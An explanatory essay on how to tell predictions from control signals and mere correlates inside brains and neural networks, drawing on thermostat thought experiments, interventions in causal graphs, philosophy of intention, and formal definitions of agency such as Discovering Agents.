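# Telling predictions apart from control signals inside a learned system

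## Why a forecast and a command can look the same

Brains and trained neural networks contain many internal signals, meaning measurable quantities inside the system, that change before a particular event. Certain neurons fire shortly before a hand moves, and certain numbers inside a language model rise shortly before the model writes a particular word. Such a signal is a *prediction* if it represents the future event and changes when the evidence about that event changes. It is a *control signal*, which neuroscientists often call a command, if it helps cause the event. It is a *mere correlate* if it accompanies the event only because both depend on a common cause. Telling these apart is a problem in neuroscience, philosophy of mind and artificial intelligence research. It is hard because the records of signal and event can be identical in all three cases.

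### One number, three devices

A box on a wall displays a number, v, at six each morning, and at seven the room is at v degrees. On Monday v is 19, on Tuesday it is 21, and on Wednesday it is 20.

Device A uses sensor measurements of the room, the outside air and the radiator to forecast how warm the room will be in an hour. It has no connection to the heater, which a caretaker runs. In device B, v is the setting of a thermostat, which compares the room's temperature with v and supplies heat until the two match. In device C, a timer runs the heater for longer on some days than on others, and the display shows the timer's minutes converted into degrees. If forty minutes of heating normally bring the room to 21 degrees, the display shows 21 when the timer is set to forty minutes. The display is not connected to the heater.

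Someone with only the two columns of figures could not tell which device was on the wall, even with another year of figures from ordinary mornings. Two experiments would help distinguish the devices.

In one test, the hand test, someone forces the display to 25 and holds it there on a morning when v would have read 21. The room warms to 25 with device B but still reaches 21 with A and C.

The other test is to open a window just after six, when the display shows v = 21. Device A's sensors detect the cold air, v drops to 17, and at seven the room is at 17. Device B keeps v at 21 and heats harder, so the room still reaches 21. Device C also keeps v at 21, but its heater stops after its forty minutes, and the room reaches 17.

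| Device | Ordinary day | Hand test: v forced to 25 | Window test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: forecast | v 21, room 21 | room 21 | v drops to 17, room 17 |
| B: thermostat setting | v 21, room 21 | room 25 | v stays 21, more heat, room 21 |
| C: copy of the timer | v 21, room 21 | room 21 | v stays 21, room 17 |

When v is about to stop matching the room, device A changes v and device B changes the room. Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*.

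The window test alone can mislead, even though it gives a different result for each device in the table. Suppose the display on the wall only repeats the setting of a thermostat in the cellar. The window test would give the same result as for device B, because a thermostat is controlling the room, but the number on the wall would have no effect. Only forcing that number shows this. Or suppose the night is so cold that device B's heater cannot keep up. The room cools while v stays the same, so B looks like C. The hand test is needed to show whether this particular signal has any influence, because the window test shows only how the whole system responds to a disturbance.

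A and C also differ less sharply from each other than either does from B. Neither a forecast nor a mere correlate affects the room, and they differ in how many kinds of evidence v responds to. In device C, v changes as it should if the caretaker resets the timer, but it does not respond to the window, a broken heater or a crowd of visitors. A forecaster that took account of the window but not the visitors would fall between A and C.

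### Why correlation and timing do not settle it

The natural first move is to measure how closely v and the temperature go together. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, shows how badly this can mislead when control is going on. Kennaway simulated a simple controller that works like a thermostat. Its output, O, grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to the gap between a setting, R, and the controlled quantity, P. That quantity is the sum of the output and an outside disturbance, D:

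rate of change of O = k(R − P), and P = O + D.

In a heated room, the output O is heat, the controlled quantity P is temperature and the disturbance D is weather. When Kennaway let the setting and the disturbance both vary randomly, the correlation between the setting and the controlled quantity was 0.998, although the setting affects that quantity only through the output. A very good forecast would correlate just as strongly with the quantity it predicts.

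The opposite error is just as easy to make. With the setting constant, the controller's output and the controlled quantity correlated at 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero, even though the output acts on that quantity directly. The output and the disturbance correlated at −0.999, although they have no direct connection. A good controller cancels the disturbance almost perfectly, so its output mirrors the weather and the temperature hardly moves. The American Prospect quotes an economics blog's example of a passenger who knows nothing about driving and watches the driver hold a constant speed over hilly roads. The pedal goes up and down while the speed stays the same, so the passenger could easily conclude that the pedal has nothing to do with speed. Many statistical methods for finding causes assume that causation produces correlation. Kennaway's controllers violate that assumption,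 and neither more data nor a small change in their parameters would restore it.

Timing doesn't distinguish a forecast from a command either, because v comes an hour before the temperature in all three devices. Columbia University's *Why social sciences are different (1)* gives the example of Christmas cards. Their sales regularly precede Christmas, so they "cause" it according to Granger causality, a statistical test for whether one event regularly comes before another, even though people buy the cards because they expect Christmas.

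Some definitions of prediction also fit commands. *Reactive, Proactive, and Inductive Agents* (Sinapayen, Masumori and Ikegami, 2019) studies how simple networks of spiking neurons might come to anticipate a stimulus. It defines a prediction as information generated inside an agent that equals the content of an external input and precedes it. That definition may be enough for the paper's experiments, but if each box counts as an agent and the temperature as its input, v meets it in devices A, B and C.

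The hand test is valid only if the hand changes the right thing in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains this using a barometer. Air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so needle and storm are correlated, but turning the needle by hand should not bring a storm. If the experimenter looks up the air pressure first and sets the needle to match, the correlation will remain even though the needle doesn't cause the storm. The change has to be "surgical", meaning that it is independent of the other causes of the outcome and can affect the outcome only through the thing changed. If the hand that forces device C's display to 25 also knocks the timer forward, the room warms up and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the display caused it.

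A null result can also mislead when there is a control loop. If someone brings a small electric heater into device B's room, the temperature may not change, because the thermostat cuts its own heat by the same amount. Kennaway observes that in some control systems, a *lack* of correlation between an imposed change and the outcome points to a causal connection. The window test uses this fact. An open window should cool the room, so if the temperature does not fall, something is probably holding it up.

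### Forecasts that people act on

Suppose device A hangs in the hall of a shared house, where everyone can read it. A forecast of 14 degrees may lead someone to light the stove, which would make the forecast false. A forecast of 22 may draw six people in to sit there, and their body heat would help make it true. Researchers call a forecast a *performative prediction* if publishing it changes the chance of the event it predicts.

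In the hall, v still drops when someone opens a window, so it is still a prediction. It also now passes the hand test, since forcing the display to 22 brings the people in and warms the room, so it is a control signal too. The definitions allow a signal to be both. A signal can also influence the room without being a target. Forcing the hall display to 14 makes the room *warmer*, because someone lights the stove, whereas Device B's room would have moved towards 14.

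### Signals that nobody labelled

With a box on a wall, one could simply open it and follow the wires. A learned system offers no such shortcut. A neural network is a long calculation containing adjustable numbers, its *weights*, of which a large language model has billions. The calculation runs in stages, or *layers*. At each layer, and for each position in the input, the network holds a list of numbers, and that list is a *hidden state*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how this works in a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Each layer reads the hidden state and adds something to it:

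new hidden state = old hidden state + what the layer contributes.

Whatever an early layer adds can therefore persist for later layers to use, or to ignore.

Training sets the weights. A program feeds the network an input with a known right answer, measures the error in the output, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced it, and makes those changes. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

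Language models are first trained on *next-token prediction*. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the start of a text, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training raises the probability of the token that actually does. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The error is about 1.39 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.25, and about 0.69 if it gave it 0.5.

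*Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes a difference between training and use. In the training it discusses, the model always continues an existing text, whatever it would have written itself. In use, it continues its own output. A program picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) stresses that the chosen token cannot be taken back and conditions everything after it. The same paper treats the model's probabilities as a *policy*, the technical term for a rule that selects actions. The model's probabilities are therefore forecasts of a finished text during training, and help to produce a new text in use.

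This procedure does not label the signals inside the system. It scores only the output, so any internal arrangement that lowers the error will do. As Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms and almost never do. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies of the company's own models "arrive inscrutable to us".

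Researchers use probes and interventions to find out what a signal does. A *probe* is a small model trained to read some property from a hidden state. In an *intervention*, the researcher sets a signal directly, overriding its usual causes, and observes what follows. *Steering* is an intervention that adds a chosen direction to a hidden state to change the network's behaviour. A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the numbers that make up the hidden state.

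Using a probe is like writing down v and the temperature every morning. It shows that information is *decodable*, meaning that a probe can read it, but not whether the network uses it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) gives a simple example in which a hidden state has two parts. One part holds all the information about the world, and the rest of the network reads only the other. A probe on the whole state will find this information, even though it doesn't affect the output. Sharkey and colleagues therefore say that probes detect correlations rather than causal variables.

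To test whether a signal controls the output or only predicts it, researchers can change the signal and see whether the output changes. Anthropic found a signal for "rabbit" inside a Claude model that was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet. When the researchers subtracted it, the line ended in "habit" instead, and when they put in a signal for "green", the line ended in "green". A probe couldn't have shown that these signals affect the ending, because it reads signals without changing them.

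A signal's published name is an unreliable guide to what kind of signal it is. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) uses probes to read from a model's hidden state, just before the model acts, whether it is about to need something from its memory. The title uses the term "control signals", but the text describes the paper's claims as "predictive rather than causal". The probes found something decodable that comes before the action, and it could still be any of the three kinds.

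Engineers sometimes know whether a forecast also acts as a command, because they designed the system that way. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) describes two roles for prediction in robots. Some robots are trained to predict the future because this improves the network's internal representations, and the finished robot acts without using an explicit forecast. In others, the forecast is also a control signal because it is an input to the part that generates movements, so a bad forecast leads to bad movements.

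The difference between these signals matters in neuroscience, interpretability and AI safety. In neuroscience, the theory of active inference holds that perception and action both reduce the mismatch between predicted and actual sensation. On this theory, the brain sends the muscles a prediction of how the movement will feel, rather than the motor command of conventional theories. *Predictive coding and motor control* proposes instead that a single neural code for wiggling a toe activates predictions in one region of the cortex and motor commands in another. In interpretability, the study of what networks learn and why they behave as they do, a signal that merely correlates with a behaviour is enough to warn of it, but changing the behaviour requires a signal that produces it. In AI safety, some arguments that a system is safe rest on the claim that it only predicts. That claim is false if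 the system's outputs are chosen for what they bring about, even if its forecasts are accurate.

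## What philosophers say separates predicting from deciding

Philosophers studied this problem in people before neuroscientists found it in neurons. A tennis player who says "I'm going to lose this match" may be predicting a loss or announcing a plan to lose on purpose. The words are the same in both cases, and so is the result if things go as the player expects.

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, counts estimates of the future, orders and expressions of intention all as predictions in a broad sense, and distinguishes them by the justification the speaker would give. A player who forecasts a loss cites evidence, such as the opponent's serve, while a player who intends to lose gives a reason for losing, such as a bribe. Anscombe refuses to rely on an intuitive grasp of the difference, and thinks introspection doesn't help either. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* notes that the appeal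 to justification depends on a further distinction, between evidence and reasons for acting, which Anscombe takes up only later in the book.

### The shopping list and the detective's record

Anscombe's best-known example doesn't appeal to reasons. A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical. Suppose, though, that both include "butter" and the man bought margarine. The detective should correct the record, but the man's mistake was in what he bought, so crossing out "butter" on his list wouldn't fix it. This is true whether he wrote the list himself, as an intention, or his wife gave it to him, as an order.

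The idea of direction of fit comes from Anscombe's shopping list example, although the term is not hers. The shopper's purchases have to fit the list, whereas a record of the purchases has to fit what was bought. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, points out that a single list of groceries could serve in either role. The role can't be determined from the list alone, so a researcher who has worked out what a signal stands for still doesn't know its direction of fit.

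The example depends on the word "mistake", though, and people decide what counts as a mistake. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, gives a version based on what tends to change rather than what ought to change. Let p be any claim, such as "there is butter in the bag". When a person perceives that p is false, a belief that p tends to disappear, while a desire that p tends to endure and disposes the person to make p true. For a prediction, p is about the future and nobody can perceive it yet, so evidence that p will turn out false has to take the place of perception.

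Smith's account of desire has two parts, persistence and a push towards making p true, and a signal can have one without the other. The display that copied the heater's timer kept its number when someone opened the window, but it did nothing about the cold. A gambler's faith in a lame horse can likewise persist without moving him to help it win. Smith says only that a desire "tends" to persist, and people often stop wanting what they learn they can't have. So if a signal gives way once to contrary evidence, that doesn't prove it is a forecast.

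The definition of a belief is also somewhat circular, because it relies on a perception that p is false, and a perception is itself a state that is supposed to fit the world. Anyone applying the definition to a brain or a network first has to find out which signals indicate that p is false, and whether that information reaches the signal under study. If it doesn't, the signal will stay the same even if it is a prediction.

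### Whether I will, and whether to

Hieronymi's *Prediction and Decision* (2026) sorts reasons by the question they bear on. A player who predicts defeat uses evidence that her opponent is better to answer the question of whether she will lose, which she could ask about anyone. A player who decides to throw the match answers the question of whether to lose, which she can ask only about herself, and she bases her answer on whatever she sees as a reason to lose. The first player forms a belief and the second an intention, though both now expect to lose.

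A stranger example shows that predicting an action, however confidently, doesn't amount to deciding to do it. In it, neuroscientists have implanted a chip in your brain that lets them control your thoughts. They tell you that they will send you for a walk at lunchtime, and you believe them. That belief won't make you walk. To make you walk intentionally, rather than just move your legs for you, the scientists have to make you decide to walk, and even knowing that you will decide is different from deciding. You will decide on the basis of something that seems to favour walking, and evidence that you are about to walk doesn't favour it.

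Many philosophers have concluded that a person cannot predict and decide the same action at once. PhilEvents' *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2015), the abstract of an Oxford talk, lists Levi, Spohn, Gilboa, Seidenfeld and Price among those who hold that rational agents cannot assign probabilities to their options while they are still choosing. Others say that predicting and deciding belong to different "standpoints". Hieronymi thinks this goes too far. People often use predictions about themselves when deciding. For example, a player might throw a match because she expects to lose anyway and wants to save her strength. Someone who knows their own tastes as well as their best friend does can also be certain that they will accept a job and still have to decide whether to take it.

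The disagreement is about whether a future can be both certain and open. Hieronymi separates being certain from being impervious to one's efforts. A patient with a genetic condition might have a 30% chance of developing a terminal illness, whatever they do. The outcome is uncertain, but there is no point in deciding whether to have the illness. With the job, the outcome is certain, but only because the decision is, so it still depends on the decision. Deciding requires no openness beyond this dependence. A person also doesn't have to take the alternative seriously in order to reject it. Someone who settles whether twice two is four rules out the answer "no" without picturing a world in which it is correct.

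An opponent can reply that the certainty about the job is really a decision. You went through the reasons for taking it, found them convincing, and so made up your mind. Hieronymi grants part of this, because the facts that ground a friend's forecast are often the facts on which you will decide. A better example therefore uses a forecast that comes from somewhere else. Suppose a friend you trust tells you that you will adopt a child. You believe it, although you can't yet see the reasons in the way your friend expects you to. As you slowly come to see them, you have no reason to become less confident in the forecast, and if anything you should become more confident. The opponent can still insist that the belief lapses when you decide, but nothing in the example requires it to.

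A person's reasons for doing something can conflict with the evidence about whether they will do it. Professor Procrastinate, for example, has good reason to write a review but good evidence that he never will. Hieronymi says he should decline the invitation, which makes the forecast one of the inputs to his decision. In *Agency and Evidence*, Marušić and Schwenkler describe the difficulty of taking such evidence into account without turning the decision into an estimate of what one will do.

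If Hieronymi is right, a mind can hold both a forecast of an action and a decision to perform it at once, with the same content. Finding one of them in a brain does not rule out the other.

### Errors that only action can remove

Shea (2013), in *Perception vs Action*, applies direction of fit to signals inside a brain. Shea was responding to the philosopher Andy Clark, who had argued that perception and action work on the same principle of reducing *prediction error*, the mismatch between the input a brain expects and the input it gets. Shea accepts that the computation may be the same but argues that brains use it in two ways. In perception, the brain adjusts its expectation to match the input, while in action it holds a goal state fixed and moves the body until the input matches it. Shea calls the adjustable states *indicative* and the fixed ones *imperative*.

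The brain can fully cancel an error in an indicative state without the agent doing anything, but an error in an imperative state remains until the agent moves. Shea's example is a goal state for blood sugar. When blood sugar falls short of the goal, the animal can't remove the error by expecting less sugar, so it has to go and get some. Shea also uses this difference to explain why an animal that minimises prediction error doesn't just sit still in a dark room.

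This criterion suits a laboratory better than Smith's because it doesn't refer to beliefs or desires. An experimenter could create a mismatch, prevent the animal from acting on it, and track the error. If the error fades because the expectation has changed to match the input, the state was indicative. If the error stays, the state may be imperative, or the brain may be slow to revise its expectation. The length of the wait matters because a target can drift over weeks if the animal keeps missing it.

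Shea allows that goal states and indicative states may be two ends of a continuum, with many cases in between. A larger gap is that the criterion sorts states without explaining what makes them different. If one computation serves both perception and action, something must determine which expectations are revised in response to errors and which produce movement. Shea leaves open what that is, and thinks the question becomes more pressing as evidence for the shared computation grows.

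### Signals with two jobs

Millikan thinks many signals describe and direct at once, and names them *pushmi-pullyu representations* after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. When a hen finds food she calls, and her chicks come and eat. The call directs the chicks to the spot, but it does them good only if there is food there, so it also describes where food is. Millikan assumes that the call leads straight to the action, without the chicks first forming a belief about food, consulting a desire to eat and working out what to do. A honeybee's dance similarly indicates where nectar is and sends other bees to it.

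Millikan argues that such a signal is simpler than a pure description or a pure instruction, and is not a combination of the two. An animal must combine facts with a goal before it can act on either, which takes a capacity for inference that a chick may lack.

The hen's call is consistent with the distinction because its two roles, reporting food and bringing the chicks to it, concern different events. The call is inaccurate if there is no food. If there is food but the chicks stay away, the call is accurate but has failed to move them. We can therefore ask about its direction of fit separately for the food and for the chicks.

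Human intentions are harder to classify as predictions or decisions. Millikan suggests that a single representation of what I am going to do both guides my action and describes my future, so that I can plan around it. A second copy for planning would waste space. Something similar may happen in movement. When people raise an arm, muscles in their legs and trunk tense before the arm is up, which keeps them from toppling. If the command to the arm also triggers this tensing, the same signal is a command for the arm and a forecast for the legs and trunk. Which of the two it is depends on which part of the body is using it.

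An intention also responds to some evidence. Millikan finds it plausible that nobody can sincerely intend to do something without believing they will do it. If so, someone who intends to get home will take another road when one is blocked, but will give up the intention on learning that every road is closed. An experimenter who makes the goal impossible and sees the signal disappear could therefore mistake an intention for a prediction. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to use a disturbance that the system can still overcome.

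The philosopher David Velleman goes further than Millikan and treats intention as a kind of belief. Holton (2009) quotes Velleman's definition in *Velleman on Intention*: intentions are "self-fulfilling expectations that are motivated by a desire for their fulfillment", and they represent themselves as such. On this view, I intend to go for a walk if I believe that I will, this belief leads me to do it, and I hold it because I want it to come true.

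The part about desire rules out the case of an insomniac who believes he won't sleep and stays awake worrying about it. His belief makes itself true, and he may even realise that it does, but he doesn't intend to stay awake. The belief passes the hand test, because removing it would let him sleep. But it still changes to fit the world, as a forecast does. If he took a strong sleeping pill, he would expect to sleep, whereas a night watchman, who intends to stay awake, would make coffee if he felt drowsy.

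Holton also reports two objections from the philosopher Rae Langton. Suppose a box contains a card that has whatever colour you believe it to have. Langton questions whether you can form a belief about its colour at all, since no evidence favours red over blue. She also questions whether you should form one even if you can, since a belief is supposed to depend on the facts, and here the card's colour depends on your belief.

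Velleman regards the first feature as a kind of freedom. As Holton explains it in *Free Will XV*, a person can be in a position to affirm any of several incompatible claims and be right whichever one they choose. Fernandes, in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, finds a related view in Joyce and Ismael, who identify a decision with a belief about that very decision. Normally one forecast is the most accurate, but in the card example red and blue would be equally accurate. These views therefore need something other than accuracy to determine which one the person believes, and in Velleman's account that is desire. So even if every intention is a belief, deciding still differs from predicting in what selects the belief.

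### What applies to a signal without reasons

Hieronymi's two questions and Anscombe's test of justification don't apply directly to a neuron, because a neuron doesn't ask itself questions or justify its firing. A possible substitute is to change the evidence for an event, then change how much the event is worth, and see which change affects the signal. This works for the weather, since a prize for rain should not change a forecast of rain. It fails for the system's own actions, because a good forecast of what a rat will do must account for where the cheese is. Hieronymi's friend likewise predicted the decision from the facts that would lead to it.

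Smith's dispositions and Shea's errors carry over much better, since neither requires awareness. So does Millikan's account of function. For Millikan, a thing's function is roughly what things of its type did that explains why they kept being reproduced. A representation is directive if its function is to guide whatever uses it towards making its content true, and descriptive if its content has to be true for its users' response to work as it should. A function may go unfulfilled most of the time, as when the eye blinks at a hundred harmless objects for each one that would have hurt it. An experimenter who changes a signal once and sees no effect may therefore have missed its function. The insomniac's worry, by contrast, does have an effect, but that effect may have played no part in why people worry. Establishing a signal's function requires some knowledge of how evolution or learning shaped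 it, which recordings of its activity don't provide.

In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) offers a test that depends less on history. It is meant to separate states that represent an outcome to be achieved from mere *triggers*, which reliably set off one behaviour. A neuron running from the spinal cord to a muscle is a trigger, because its firing can make the muscle contract in only one way. By contrast, a state in a monkey's premotor cortex, a region involved in preparing movements, can lead the monkey to grasp an object using different movements if the object is slippery or a finger is injured. For Ward, a state needs this flexibility to count as a representation. Its contribution must also be specific, in that small changes to the state make small changes to the outcome. Signals that keep the body balanced help with throwing a ball, but they don't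 represent the throw because their contribution isn't specific in this way.

The weak point in Ward's test is what counts as a different behaviour. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if those are two ways of moving blood, then the heart represents a goal after all. Ward suggests that the answer could depend on the purpose of the explanation or on which differences the receiving system distinguishes, but admits that both suggestions have problems. Theorists in a rival tradition model signals as messages between a sender and a receiver, and call a signal more imperative the more rigidly the receiver responds to it. That seems to reverse Ward's test. Ward replies that they assume the signal is a representation and ask only what kind of content it has.

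Ward's test is stricter than the definition of a control signal, which requires only that a signal help cause an event. The spinal neuron meets that definition when it makes a muscle contract, even though it has no goal. To show that the premotor state has a goal, an experimenter has to change the state and see the outcome change with it, then put obstacles in the monkey's way and see the grasp succeed by another route.

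## Formal definitions that separate predictors from agents

Computer scientists have tried to turn tests like Ward's into a procedure that works for any system, using the mathematics of cause and effect.

### Seeing a value and setting it

A *causal graph* is a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. For device C, the wall display that copied the heater's timer, the variables are the timer M, the display V and the room temperature T. Arrows run from M to V and from M to T, but no arrow connects V and T.

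To calculate how likely a combination of values is, one multiplies the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes:

P(m, v, t) = P(m) × P(v | m) × P(t | m).

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the timer runs for forty minutes on half the mornings, which brings the room to 21 degrees, and for sixty minutes on the rest, which brings it to 25. Anyone who sees V = 25 can be sure the room will reach 25, because only the longer setting produces that reading. So P(T = 25 | V = 25) = 1.

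Now suppose someone forces the display to 25 without looking at the timer. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, this is do(V = 25). The display's usual causes no longer fix it, so its factor drops out of the calculation and the others stay as they were:

P(m, t | do(V = 25)) = P(m) × P(t | m).

The timer is still equally likely to be at forty or sixty minutes, so P(T = 25 | do(V = 25)) = ½. For the thermostat, device B, this probability and P(T = 25 | V = 25) would both be 1. A record of ordinary mornings gives only P(T = 25 | V = 25), so the hand test is needed to find P(T = 25 | do(V = 25)).

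An experimenter can also make a *soft intervention*, which changes how a variable responds to its causes without fixing its value. For example, the experimenter could rewire the display to show half the timer's minutes.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses soft interventions to define an agent. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its outputs affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

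Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy. It ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. X is the mouse's final position, and U is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. A mouse that heads right gets the cheese with probability

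0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

Heading left gives 0.30, so right is better. If the ice gets so slippery that p falls to 0.25, these figures swap, and the mouse should aim left to slip right. They also swap if q falls to 0.1. If both change, right is better again. In general, the advantage of right over left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), which is positive when p and q are both above or both below one half.

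A mouse that always turns right may be trying to reach the cheese or just have a habit of turning right. One can test this by changing p or q, letting the mouse discover the change, and seeing whether it starts turning left.

To represent this test in a graph, Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable with a *mechanism variable*, which determines how the ordinary one depends on its causes. The mechanism of X is p, the mechanism of U is q, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's decision rule. Picking the mouse up once and putting it down on the left changes X on a single trial, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. Changing the ice for every trial changes the mechanism of X. The experimenter then waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle before recording its decision rule.

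The discovery procedure starts by finding the arrows. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, the experimenter holds everything else fixed, varies one of the pair and checks whether the other changes. In the mouse example, this gives arrows from both p and q to the decision rule.

The experimenter then has to find out what the mouse adapts *for*. An arrow between two mechanisms is *terminal* if it passes two checks. The arrow from q to the decision rule passes both. First, the experimenter removes any effects that getting the cheese has on other variables, and the mouse still adapts to q. Then the experimenter removes the effect of the mouse's choice on its position, and the mouse stops adapting to q. The arrow from p fails the first check because the mouse stops responding to the slipperiness of the ice once its position has no effect on whether it gets the cheese.

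A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points into its mechanism, and a *utility*, something the system pursues for its own sake, if a terminal arrow points out of its mechanism. So D is a decision, U is its utility, and the mouse's position is only a means to the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure is correct under certain assumptions, some of them strong. Every agent must respond optimally to each change, and only an agent's decision may adapt for the sake of its effects. The procedure would therefore fail to identify a mouse as an agent if the mouse never noticed the new ice. It also wrongly counts two agents as one if they share a utility, as when a robot helps a person achieve the person's own goal.

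### A thermostat and a rain forecaster

The thermostat passed the hand test and the window test, but it fails this one. Kenton and colleagues imagine altering the heater so that it cools the room. An existing thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was too cold, making the room even colder. The thermostat can handle an open window, which changes the room, but not the altered heater, which changes the effect of the thermostat's output. A control signal therefore doesn't have to belong to an agent.

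If the designers had known about the cooling, though, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction in reinforcement learning, where a program tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. The finished policy usually doesn't adapt when the effects of its actions change, but the training process would.

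A rain forecaster is harder to classify. Suppose engineers train a program to forecast rain and score it for accuracy, and its forecast F has no effect on the rain R. If the climate changes and the engineers retrain the program, its forecasts change, so an arrow runs from the mechanism of R to the mechanism of F. The program would adapt this way even if its forecasts had no effects, and in a model that contains only F and R, they have none to remove, so the arrow fails the second check and the forecaster isn't an agent.

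Adding the score, S, to the model changes that. If the score starts to penalize missed storms more than false alarms, retraining will raise the forecasts, but only as long as the forecasts affect the score. The forecast, F, is therefore now a decision, and S is its utility. Rain is still not a utility, because the program would stop tracking the climate if the score no longer depended on rain.

Kenton and colleagues get the same kind of result for an *actor-critic* system, a reinforcement learning design with two parts. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring and is scored only on accuracy. The actor chooses actions based on those estimates. The procedure classifies the critic's estimate as a decision with accuracy as its utility, so a system that only predicts can still be an agent in this sense. When Kenton and colleagues treat the two parts as a single system, that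 system also has an incentive to influence the reward, which means an accurate predictor can be part of an agent that pursues something other than accuracy.

One could test whether the rain forecaster aims at rain by letting its forecasts affect the weather. Suppose a city starts seeding clouds whenever the forecast is above 50%. If the program's weights are fixed, it will keep forecasting the same way. If the engineers retrain it on scores collected after the seeding starts, it may learn to forecast rain more often, because forecasting rain now makes rain more likely. Its utility would still be accuracy, but it would achieve some of that accuracy by changing the weather. Consequence-invariant training is designed to prevent this by ensuring that the effects of a model's outputs never influence which model training selects.

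### A system's own outputs are not evidence

A system that both predicts and acts also has to distinguish what it did from what it observed. Ortega and Braun (2009) argue in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* that it must treat its own past actions as interventions and count only what it observes from the world as evidence. They compare the system to a statistician who fits a model to data and then uses the model to simulate more. She would never add the simulated data to the real data as evidence, because it only reflects what the model already contained. But if she sends the simulated data to the source and gets new data back, the new data is evidence.

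Suppose a prize is on the left or the right with equal chance, and a model learns from recordings of experts who always know where it is. The model now has to choose for itself without being told. Half of the experts went left, so it picks left with probability ½. Suppose it does pick left, and then treats that choice like any other entry in the recordings. The probability that an expert goes left is 1 if the prize is on the left and 0 if it is on the right, so Bayes' rule gives

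P(prize left | chose left) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

The model is now certain that the prize is on the left, and it would have been just as certain of the right if it had picked right. The correct calculation leaves out the factor for the choice, because the prize's location did not influence it:

P(prize left | do(choose left)) = ½.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this kind of error a *self-delusion* in *Shaking the foundations*. It requires a hidden common cause, here the prize's location, which guided the experts but which the model can't observe. If the model could observe the location, both calculations would give the same answer. More recordings wouldn't help, because the model is already right about the experts.

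The error can persist despite repeated feedback. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert to be imitated pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that treated its own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs of twenty pulls. In one of these runs it pulled arm 3 nineteen times, although only five of the twenty pulls paid out. An imitator that treated its pulls as interventions found the best arm in all three of its runs.

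The imitator kept pulling arm 3 after losing because it treated its own pulls as evidence of which arm was best, as if the expert had made them. The expert is six times as likely to pull arm 3 if it is the best arm (0.6 against 0.1), so each pull multiplies the odds of arm 3 over any other arm by six. A loss is a third as likely if arm 3 is the best (0.25 against 0.75), so it divides those odds by three. Together, a pull and a loss double the odds that arm 3 is the best. If the imitator treats the pull as an intervention, the pull itself doesn't change the odds, and the loss cuts them to a third.

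Language models can make the same error because their own output becomes part of their input. A person who writes that cheeseburgers are on the menu has probably seen the menu. A model may generate that sentence without any such information, yet still treat it as evidence about the menu. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that keeps returning to cheeseburgers after a customer has corrected it. They expect the effect to be small when the rest of the conversation makes the hidden facts clear.

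The proposed remedy is to change training so that the model makes its own choice and an expert then shows what they would have done at that point. Training penalises the model for giving the expert's choice a low probability, but the model's own choice stays in the history. This requires an expert to be present, because recordings don't show what the expert would have done once the model departs from them.

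If we ask the model where the prize is right after it picks left, its answer would show whether it treated its choice as an action or as an observation, but not whether the choice was a control signal. The deluded model treats its own choice as though it had watched an expert make it, but that choice still determines where the model looks for the prize.

### What the verdict depends on

Kenton and colleagues' procedure gives different results depending on which variables the modeller includes. In one of their examples, a designer draws a blueprint, a factory uses it to build a thermometer, and the thermometer's readings are either correct or incorrect. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility. If the modeller leaves out only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the modeller leaves out only correctness, the thermometer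 becomes the utility. Each description is reasonable, but it classifies the thermometer only relative to the variables in that model.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the definition does not specify what makes a variable a mechanism. The mouse's situation can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only when they are included. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue more broadly that every measurement of agency depends on prior choices, including where to draw the system's boundary and which changes to count as adaptation. For example, a fixed rule can seem adaptive because its output varies with its input, or unadaptive because it always gives the same output for the same input.

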